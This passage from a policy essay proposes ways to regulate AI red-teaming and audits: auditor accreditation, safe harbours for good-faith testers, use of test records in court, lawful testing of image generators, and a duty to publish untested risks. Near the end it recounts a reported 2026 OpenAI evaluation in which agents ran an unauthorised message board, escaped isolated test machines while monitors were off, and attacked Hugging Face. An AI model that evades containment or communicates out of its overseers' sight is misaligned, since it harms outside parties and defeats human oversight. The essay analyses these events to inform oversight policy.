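Someone also has to check the auditors. Under DORA, the bank examines its testers' qualifications, and the authority can veto the contract. The testers need either certification from an accreditation body or a commitment to a formal code of conduct. A veto takes little effort, and regulators could use it for AI from the first day, but it doesn't show whether an auditor did a good job.

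Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This body would write standards, inspect audits, and fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. One way to inspect an audit would be to give a second auditor the same access and see whether it reaches the same conclusion. This would roughly double the cost of each audit inspected, so the body could do it for only a sample. Much of the body's board would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and the government would approve its standards, to limit the influence of the companies it affects.

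They also propose accreditation in tiers, with extra qualifications in subjects such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do technical work on an audit, which would help academics enter the field. A rule like DORA's five references, by contrast, would exclude many capable newcomers. The opposite danger is that legislators suddenly create a large market and companies fill it with cheap, shallow audits. Raising the standard of accreditation in stages would reduce both problems.

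### Protecting people who test in good faith

A researcher who tries to hijack the email assistant from her own account may break its terms of service. The company could close her account or threaten to sue, even if she intends only to report the flaw. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council explained that existing legal protections cover software security testing. Laws would need to mention bias, toxicity and other harmful outputs explicitly to protect researchers who test for them.

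A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues recommend one that covers lawsuits and account closures. To qualify, testers would have to follow published rules, report flaws responsibly, and not take or misuse sensitive data. A court could decide afterwards whether they had met the conditions, which would make it harder for a criminal to pass as a researcher. Developers can promise on their websites not to retaliate, without waiting for legislators.

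A safe harbour also needs to specify whom researchers should contact. At the same workshop, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said this was unclear when the flaw is in a model that other companies build on. Someone who finds a weakness in the email assistant may have to warn the email company, the developer of the underlying model, and every other company that uses that model.

Paid auditors may refuse to audit the most dangerous systems for fear of being sued. A developer might sue if its share price falls after a critical report, and most auditors have far less money than the companies they examine. Brundage and colleagues support protecting auditors who follow best practices from liability, but not if that leaves victims with nobody to sue. They are also wary of shielding developers from liability in return for a shallow audit.

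### Test records in court

If a law made all test records secret, lawyers might stop discouraging tests, but victims would lose their best evidence that a company knew about a flaw.

American law on transport accidents offers a compromise. Courts can't admit the National Transportation Safety Board's report on the probable cause of a crash in a suit for damages, but they can admit its investigators' factual findings. An AI law could similarly let victims use the log of attacks, the dates and the fixes as evidence, while protecting an auditor's opinions and engineers' frank discussion of causes. Companies would still have some reason to avoid recording a flaw, so the law should require a complete log and punish deliberate omissions more severely than the flaws.

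### When a successful test would be a crime

In Britain, the United States and many other countries, it is a crime to make or possess child sexual abuse images, and good intentions may be no defence for a red team that gets an image generator to produce one. Testers can check separately whether the model produces adult nudity and whether it depicts children, but neither test proves that it would refuse to combine them. If a law required developers to test for this risk without changing the criminal law, they might have to commit a crime to comply.

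To address this problem, the UK government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill in November 2025 that would let approved bodies, such as AI developers and child-protection organisations, test whether models can generate this material. Authorisation is safer than a general exemption for researchers, which offenders could exploit, but it limits the work to a small number of testers. The permission should come with rules for deleting the images and supporting the people who have to look at them. Where no such permission exists, developers should explain in their scope statements that the law prevented a direct test and describe what they did instead.

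### The alternative of publishing and explaining

A legislature that isn't ready to require particular tests could require a scope statement. Developers could still lawfully skip tests, but each would have to publish a list of its serious risks and the settings in which it runs its models, state which ones it had tested, and explain why it had not tested the others. DORA similarly requires banks to explain omissions, but to the authority rather than the public.

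A duty to publish and explain would be quick to introduce, because it needs no definition of adequate red teaming and few new testers. It also suits a period of uncertainty. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* describes the dilemma behind California's SB 53: early rules may entrench bad policies, but waiting may leave people exposed. The duty would add what companies did not test to California's disclosures, which is the evidence they are least likely to volunteer.

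OpenAI's evaluations in the summer of 2026 show how the two duties would differ. Suppose both duties applied to models used only inside a company, and the full mandate followed DORA.

| | Full mandate | Publish and explain |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation of the test machines | Outsiders try to break it | OpenAI states whether anyone has tried, and if not, why |
| Monitors not running on these evaluations | Outsiders test whether staff notice misbehaving agents | OpenAI states that the monitors are off and gives the reason |
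| Agents' unauthorised message board, seen in late May | A repair plan with the cause, a deadline and the staff responsible | A correction to any claim that agents on separate tasks can't communicate |
| Work involved | About 300 working days for five testers over 12 weeks | Perhaps 20 working days |

Testing under the full mandate would have had a better chance of finding the way out of the isolated machines, which the agents soon found. The mandate would also have required OpenAI to look for the cause of the problems seen in May before declaring them fixed. But a 12-week test prompted by the May warning would have ended in the second half of August, more than a month after the break-in. To prevent the attack, the law would also have had to require OpenAI to suspend the evaluations until a retest showed that the repairs worked.

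Any benefit to Hugging Face from a published scope statement would have come before publication, when somebody at OpenAI had to write down why the monitors were off. Hugging Face could have done little with the information itself. If having to give a reason had persuaded OpenAI to turn the monitors on, they might have raised the alarm in time, and 20 days of paperwork would have achieved as much as 300 days of testing. But OpenAI might equally have cited limited resources without anyone questioning it.

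That second outcome is the main weakness of publishing and explaining. A regulator could address it if it had the power to reject poor explanations and order the missing tests. Developers with good reasons for their omissions would then avoid unnecessary tests, and the scarce outside testers could focus on the gaps that companies had failed to justify. The regulator would need an auditor to check that the statements were true. The regulator should also receive a confidential version of the statements, because a public list of unmonitored systems would help attackers.
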